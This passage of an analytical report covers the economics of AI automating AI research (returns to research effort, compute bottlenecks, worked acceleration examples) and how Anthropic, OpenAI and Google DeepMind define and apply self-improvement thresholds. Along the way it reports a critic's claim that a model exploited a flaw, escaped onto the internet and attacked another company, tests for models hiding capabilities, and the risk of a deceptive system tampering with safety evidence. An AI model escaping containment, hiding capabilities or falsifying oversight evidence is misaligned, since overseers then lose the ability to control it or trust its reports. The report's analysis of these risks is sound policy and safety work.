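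METR read the private version of the report, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

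"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible description of an estimate just below two. But it made readers more certain than Anthropic's own staff were about the one number its policy depended on.

The episode also shows that Anthropic can have an interest in understating its progress as well as exaggerating it. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, so it makes sense to discount the staff survey and the code figures. But in the risk report, a higher number would have brought Anthropic closer to its own threshold, and it chose the lower description. Readers therefore can't correct for Anthropic's interests simply by marking every figure down.

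### What companies would have to disclose

Anthropic proposes that developers report how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. These proposals are useful, but each company still chooses its own definitions. METR was also going to examine how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through METR's visit.

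Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports from companies, including the figures needed to test Tadepalli's argument. Companies would report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. If they did so every quarter, readers could see whether experiment compute had grown along with AI's help.

Algorithmic efficiency, another item on their list, would measure software progress more directly than a benchmark index does. A company could report how much compute it needs, using its latest methods, to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If efficiency used to improve fourfold a year, doubling the pace would make that sixteenfold. Because the level is fixed, the measure would still work after models reached the top of their benchmarks, although someone would have to choose a level that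 still mattered for newer models. Anthropic's redactions include estimates of this kind. A ratio reveals much less than the methods behind it, but a rival might still learn from it that large gains are possible.

None of these figures would show how fast a company would have progressed without AI. The most direct way to find out would be to withhold the newest model from some randomly chosen projects and compare their progress with the rest. But a company racing its competitors has little reason to slow part of its own research to measure this. Without such a trial, the clearest sign that AI was speeding up research would be several quarters of faster efficiency gains while staff numbers and experiment compute followed their earlier trends.

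## Whether each improvement would make the next one faster

If AI systems took over AI research completely, better software would supply more research labour, but improvements would get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Progress would keep speeding up only if labour grew fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Economists express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort (*r*). Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, and estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

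### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for the way research improves technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods can train a model as good as last year's with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how fast *A* is rising. *E* is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or automated, adjusted for their skill and speed.

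The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, some of the new researchers duplicate what others are doing. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

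growth rate of *A* = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

With a fixed research staff, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring quickly and buying more chips.

Under full automation, *E* grows along with *A*. If a software improvement halves the compute that an automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. *E* is then a constant times *A*, and the growth rate becomes

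growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

where *c* is another constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. This is the same as saying that *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. In practical terms, each time the total research effort so far doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. When *r* is above 1, each round of improvement more than pays for the next.

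The step from *A* to *E* is easy to justify when software needs less compute to run, but harder when it becomes more capable. For gains in capability, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises proportionally, an assumption they call potentially questionable. A model twice as good by some measure might be worth far more than two of the old models, or hardly more than one.

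### Two worked examples

To see how fast the loop could run, Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, averages of estimates from three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of software progress. Reaching ten times that pace takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

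4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

With *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 1, the difference is −0.3, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The same nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1.23^9 − 1) / (1.23 − 1) ≈ 107 months

or about nine years.

| | *λ* = 1.40, *β* = 1.01 | *λ* = 0.7, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
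| Ninth doubling | About 16 days | About 2 years |
| All nine | 17 months | 9 years |

Both examples start at today's pace, but full automation might begin with a sudden jump in research labour. If that jump made software progress ten times faster on the first day, all the times in the table would shrink tenfold. Even with *r* at 0.7, software would become 512 times better in about 11 months, although each of the nine doublings would take longer than the last. So an *r* below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a dangerous burst of progress.

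The tenfold pace in the first example also applies only to software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. If that is right and compute stops growing, software progress at ten times today's pace would make overall progress about five times as fast as it is now.

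### What the data say about *r*

When software improves at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill first used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates of *r* were 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning the interval was wider, from 0.38 to 2.71.

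They then tried figures from OpenAI, where compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, *r* comes to about 0.96. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other estimates, including one of 0.83 for computer chess, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12. The chess estimate is among the lowest, which is a little worrying for the early camp because chess has unusually good data: researchers can follow the ratings of chess programs over time. However, chess programs are very different from language models.

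Some of the errors probably make *r* look too low. Language-model researchers borrow from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique made popular in computer vision. If the number of researchers in those fields, many of them at universities, grew more slowly than company staff, then total effort grew more slowly than the figures imply, and *r* is higher than estimated. Most estimates also leave out progress in post-training.

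An error in the other direction, which would overstate *r*, may be larger. Software and compute improved together, and some software helps only with a lot of compute. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. With a fixed supply of chips, improvements of this kind would stop, and *r* would be lower than in the past.

The separate values of *λ* and *β* are even less certain than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a *λ* above 1 unrealistic, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The uncertainty affects the worked example because speed there depends on the difference between the exponents. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* lowered to keep *r* at 1.39, progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17.

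### The size of the automated workforce

Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers also assumes that a model's output in a run of up to eight hours equals a day of expert work. That assumption is generous, since the models in those runs did not perform at expert level.

This workforce is far outside the range in which the equation has been tested. If a company had 2,000 human researchers, 20 million would be 10,000 times as many. With *λ* at 0.7, software progress would become about 630 times faster, and a year's worth would take 14 hours. With *λ* at 1.40, it would become about 400,000 times faster, and a year's worth would take about 80 seconds, which is impossible because nobody can run a useful experiment in that time. The equation was built for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. It may still describe the balance between effort and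 difficulty fairly well, but something has to limit how much such a sudden increase in labour can speed up progress.

### Compute for experiments

The most obvious limit is compute for experiments, since automation would multiply the number of researchers but not the number of chips. If research effort is compute to the power of two-thirds times labour to the power of one-third, labour growth counts for only a third as much, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* all fall below 1. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

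That conclusion depends on the weights. The same estimate would be 0.95 with the equal weights that Cotra used for Anthropic's speed-up, and 1.04 with the weight of 0.55 on labour that Greenblatt proposed. Ho and Whitfill based their weights on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. They adjusted the budget for research staff, share-based pay and other factors.

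All these versions assume that extra labour always helps to some degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They estimated the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between compute and staff from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If *σ* is above 1, the two can largely replace each other, for instance when careful thought about an experiment's design saves several failed attempts. If it is below 1, research needs both, and whichever is scarce limits progress.

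They got opposite answers. When they counted compute directly, *σ* was 2.58, so labour could replace compute easily. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, *σ* was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more labour without more experiments adds nothing. Better software doesn't help much in the second case, because it raises the effective compute for experiments and for frontier models equally, and the experiments have to grow with the frontier models.

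The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but with estimates this far apart, nobody can be confident that the ratio stayed constant. The first result is also fragile, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute.

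People who expect an explosion reply that small experiments can often predict what will work in large ones, and that better researchers would find better ways to make these predictions. They can also argue that researchers found improvements that pay off only at scale because companies kept buying more chips, which gave researchers good reason to look for methods that used them. An AI told to improve itself on fixed compute would instead look for methods that worked well in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

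Software progress could accelerate a great deal even if compute is a real bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 post by Tom Davidson, uses a formula in which compute and labour both matter and *σ* is about 0.83. Under this formula, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. Compute would therefore stop the acceleration, but only once a year's progress took about 12 days. This would count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

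### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. In coding, mathematics and much of AI research, models can instead learn from attempts that a computer checks. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment, so an AI could improve quickly at building AI but slowly at medicine.

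Ho and Whitfill think an explosion is less likely if most software progress has come from better data, as Patel and Han's comparison suggests for pretraining. But AI can also do much of the work of improving data. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, while developers can probably keep producing new practice problems.

Tasks that AI can't do at all are a different kind of limit, and Tadepalli's paper is the most detailed attempt to measure it. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, how much of that work each unit of compute does. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

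Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the threshold, by dividing a growth rate of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. In his model, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do, which gives returns of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, while efficiency alone was too slow in 37%.

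Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and there are good reasons to agree. His model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the largest obstacle. It also assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI, so once the horizon passes a month, AI is assumed to be able to do every task that takes a month or less. The rejected research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are evidence against that assumption. We should probably be less confident about capability than 3.45 implies, and the finding that efficiency is the tighter limit depends on that figure.

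*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) widens the model to include several research sectors and the money that a growing economy puts back into research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But this result comes from a model, and Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

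### Training time and parallel work

Extra researchers can't shorten the wait for a three-month training run. Forethought replies in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have always made training more efficient, so runs and experiments could become shorter and shorter. That would reduce the delay, but a developer can't get the full benefit of an efficiency gain in both speed and quality. If efficiency doubles, the developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

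In the first worked example, the ninth doubling takes 16 days. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month run, each run would have to produce nearly six doublings, a roughly fiftyfold improvement, to match that pace.

Some discoveries also have to come one after another, because researchers need the first result before they can think of the second experiment. In the standard equation, though, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that this is implausible for the enormous workforces that automation would create. He still thinks that automating research would probably produce an explosion, but this limit on parallel work makes past growth a poorer guide to whether it would.

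There is already some evidence that returns diminish quickly. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. When people did the work, each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in labour, and returns fell much more slowly. If agents stay like this, a company running a million of them would mostly get the same easy improvements from each one. Better models may keep finding improvements for longer, so it is useful to track how much agents spend before their progress stops.

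### Acceleration before full automation

Most of this work asks what happens once AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration could sustain itself while people still do part of the research. In their model it does so if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

They put the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that METR used at Anthropic, so tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

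In a year of progress, software triples and the index rises by about seven points. Each point raises research effort by about 15%, compounded, so research effort roughly triples too. That is just enough to triple the software again the next year with no new staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as they estimated in a survey, each point raised their productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff are only one input into research. If labour counts for half, four times the labour only doubles research effort, and each point raised research effort by about 4%.

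By this September 2026 calculation, AI progress had not reached self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The latest points probably helped researchers more than the first ones did, so the average over all 16 understates the recent gain per point. The twelvefold gain informally reported at Anthropic would work out at about 17% a point over the same 16 points. However, staff there were using newer models, which presumably score higher, so the true figure per point would be lower.

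The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the 9% estimate would already exceed it. But OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs have started to grow much faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't establish whether AI research has passed the threshold.

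Acceleration could also be real but short-lived. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute, training would still use half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

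Money and hardware could keep progress accelerating after the software loop weakened, because better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives 65% for the slower loop of improving chip designs and technology, and 80% for the slowest loop, producing more chips.

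### The shape of the curve

In the first worked example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If that pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months and software would become infinitely good, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Nobody in the field expects it to happen, so the question is when the equation stops describing software progress.

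Ord argues that the acceleration would stop earlier than most models imply, because those models treat improvement as continuous, although each round of self-improvement takes time. He proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough. They do in a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, where the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take four years. But if every round takes at least a day, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and growth stays finite however large each improvement is.

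Growth could still be faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises. Capability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would fit this pattern, but it would not necessarily be heading for a singularity. In the path Ord finds most plausible, progress begins at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, each step takes less time and growth accelerates. Once the steps can't get any shorter, growth settles at a high but steady percentage rate. It later levels off as the system nears some limit, which might be hardware, data or the current kind of neural network.

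For people trying to keep control of AI, how fast progress becomes along the way matters more than its mathematical limit. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

He also shows that short-term measurements can't prove what the loop will do in the long run. Two processes can look the same for a year and then separate, one speeding up and the other slowing down. The choice of measure also matters. Chess programs' ratings rise in a roughly straight line, but the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. A model's time horizon could even become infinite if it stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it were good at nothing else. Many models of the loop treat *A* as efficiency, so strictly they describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. How much smarter the systems would become is still mostly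 an open question.

### Measurements that would narrow *r*

The rate of efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Progress accelerated in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The best measure is the compute needed to *run* a model at a fixed level of ability, since that determines how many automated researchers the chips can support, but most existing estimates of *r* use the compute needed to train one.

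The measurements don't have to be perfect. If *β* is 1, nine doublings take about 47 months when *r* is 0.95 and 35 months when *r* is 1.05. These two loops behave in opposite ways in the long run, but they would look much alike for the first three years. Knowing whether *r* is nearer 0.7 or 1.4 is far more useful than distinguishing 0.95 from 1.05.

Past data will probably never be good enough to show whether each improvement would make the next one faster, because software, staff and compute all grew at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improved the software. Another would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. But a test at frontier scale needs as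 much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary how much AI labour its teams get, which is easier than hiring and reassigning people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If compute and labour have equal weight and *λ* is about 1, the answers should be around 41%, 41% and 100%. Answers near zero for the first two and 100% for the third would mean that adding one input is useless without adding the other, and that a shortage of chips would soon hold back a large increase in automated researchers. Managers might guess badly, so a company would learn more by giving some teams ten times as many agents but no more chips, and checking after a few months how much less compute their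 methods need to train an equally good model.

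## The capability thresholds that companies have set

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which a model must have stronger safeguards. Developers set thresholds early because it is hard to agree on precautions once a valuable model is finished and rivals are catching up. Each threshold pairs a test with a list of duties. If the test is vague, a company can argue that its model is still below the threshold, and if the duties are weak, crossing the threshold changes little.

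Anthropic has loosened its commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones might only take the lead. That worry is reasonable, but the change makes the strictest safeguards in the policy close to advisory.

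### The tests

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. A company can reach the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. One is a replacement test, which Anthropic meets if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

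The other is a doubling test, which Anthropic meets if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities as a whole improving at twice the normal rate. The new rate has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

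In Anthropic's example of doubling, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two years of gains happen in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one, as in Cotra's calculation.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold several times. An earlier version would be met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In April it clarified that the doubling in its current threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. In July it added that the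 threshold would not be met if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI tools only restored that pace, even though progress would then be twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in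 2024. For example, an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework ties each capability level to a security standard on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which security level 4 should stop most attacks by well-resourced states.

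| Company | What is measured | Level | Evidence accepted | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | The company's own determination | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, externally reviewed risk reports |
| Anthropic | Effect | AI progress twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation | Observed or expected progress | The same |
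| OpenAI, High | Effect on staff | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer | Capability tests and the advice of an internal safety group | Strong security, and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability or effect | A superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast for several months | The same | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
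| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Effect | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Early-warning tests and the company's review | RAND level 3 security and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability | A model can replace any team working on AI at similar cost | The same | RAND level 4 security and a safety case |

The companies' thresholds are far apart. A laboratory whose progress had doubled because of AI could be over Anthropic's threshold, but it would have to go two and a half times faster still to meet OpenAI's measure of speed for Critical. Google gives no number for "substantially", so nobody outside the company can tell when its threshold would apply.

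OpenAI attaches the toughest consequence to its top level, but it is unclear what would count as reaching that level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has never explained how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from the models that already beat people at narrow tasks, and has not defined the safeguards that would let development resume. Both criticisms seem right. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than skilled people at speeding up a training script, but that alone does not make it a superhuman scientist, so OpenAI has to specify what else is needed.

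### How OpenAI rates its own models

GPT-6 Astra falls short of High in self-improvement on the evidence in its system card, because it scored too low on OpenAI's set of real research bugs. This seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's belief that it has built an automated research intern. But a rating below High is defensible, because High requires the ability of a mid-career engineer, and the agents still often needed a person to step in on longer tasks.

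Outsiders have had little chance to check whether a company has crossed its self-improvement threshold. According to the same essay, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity and whether it hid what it could do, but none tested it for self-improvement. METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol covered some aspects of self-improvement, but OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold.

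Cybersecurity provides an example of such a decision. In July 2026, critics told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its Critical threshold for hacking. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said a model had exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's code, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. He said OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this did not meet it. The threshold could also be read as requiring the model to exploit a more severe class of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High, but later announced, after further results, that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities.

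The wording "cannot rule out" is useful because the company doesn't have to wait for proof. It would matter even more for self-improvement, where the evidence is likely to stay ambiguous for longer. It's clear whether a hacking agent has broken into a network, but people can argue for months about whether an agent is as good as a research scientist.

### Anthropic's declaration of 10 November

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, placed the model well below the company's human researchers and found that the model's contribution to faster research was in line with existing trends. The August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

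*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a passage in the paperwork for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

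One day before that last filing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The two documents can both be right, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

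Anthropic's claim to meet the doubling test does not mean that an existing model can start recursive self-improvement. A company can meet the test while people still choose every research direction, and doubling the pace does not amount to an intelligence explosion. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

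The declaration was still more than a formality. Under the policy, a doubling counts only if the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration. By declaring the threshold met, Anthropic was therefore also telling investors, in a legal document, that it expected its progress to keep speeding up. This is a weaker claim than self-sustaining acceleration, because buying more chips could keep progress speeding up even if the returns to research effort in its software were below 1.

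The basis for it is hard to judge. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR found it plausible that it had. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind by November or was relying more than before on the word "expect".

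### What Anthropic now has to do

Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy lists five things it plans to do at this threshold. It will complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings. It will become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways round its safeguards. It will publish risk reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent party.

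Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, before the declaration. It reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished the goal on finding weaknesses on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against its paid outsiders. However, that goal concerned safeguards against customers misusing models for biological and chemical weapons, which do little about a model that helps build its successor inside the company. Recording development matters more for that risk, but Anthropic acknowledges in its recommendations that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a safety assessment, and that a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence.

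The recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a hostile state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic's commitment to delay development until it can make such arguments applies in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon build a model beyond the threshold. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model already has its catastrophic risks under control, in which case Anthropic has to match them. Neither commitment requires any company to stop if several are close together in development and one of them is careless.

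It is also unclear when the duties begin. The commitments to delay and the strictest rule on outside review apply to "highly capable" models, by which Anthropic means models that cross the threshold. Anthropic has declared that it has met the threshold as a company, but it has not named any model that has. A strict reader could conclude that these duties have not started yet, although one of the commitments to delay also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. The next risk report should settle some of this. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027.

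According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the filing of 2 November that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to guarantee this. Such a rule would restrict recursive self-improvement directly, which none of the five planned safeguards does. Its strength would depend on what counts as effective supervision, since a person who approves a thousand decisions a day can hardly examine each one properly.

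Three weeks after the declaration, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy's plans for this threshold did not require the pause. The threshold concerns the company's own research, which a pause on release does not by itself slow.

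### Ability or effect

A test of ability can give a warning before any speed-up has happened, because a developer can run it on a new model before putting the model to work. But the test uses a few dozen tasks to represent a whole job. Models do best on tasks that a computer can score, so a model might pass and still produce research like the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected. A model might also fail because of poor instructions or too small a budget, and then do much better when hundreds of researchers use it every day. As models improve, the easy tests stop distinguishing between them and developers have to rely on judgement, which is why Anthropic found its old threshold so hard to apply.

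A test of effect measures what people are worried about, but it gives its result late. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each one used to score about two points higher than the last on some index, with individual scores scattering by about two points around the trend. If the pace doubles, scores rise by four points a model. Three models are too few to confidently tell the new trend from luck. That takes a fourth, which comes out nine months after the first, and by then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in eighteen months. The real delay is longer, because the research behind each model took place well before its release.

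Anthropic avoids much of this delay by allowing itself to declare a doubling that it only expects. This makes the declaration harder to check, because readers can verify a trend in published scores but have to take a confidential forecast on trust. The choice still seems right, because a threshold that a company can recognize only in hindsight is of little use for deciding what to do next, and a false alarm does far less harm than a missed doubling when the duties are this mild.

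Another problem with tests of effect is that they must explain a change in the rate of progress as well as measure it. Progress might double because the company bought more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects happened in part at Anthropic. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial share of the increase. This standard has to be low because nobody can observe how the same company would have progressed without its AI.

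The obvious remedy is to use a test of ability as an early warning and a test of effect to confirm it. In its policy, Anthropic raises the possibility of adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and that would trigger milder safeguards. A threshold at 1.5 times the normal pace would have given its staff and METR something to act on in the summer, when the argument was over whether the pace was just below or just above twice normal.

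### Better indicators, and models that never leave the company

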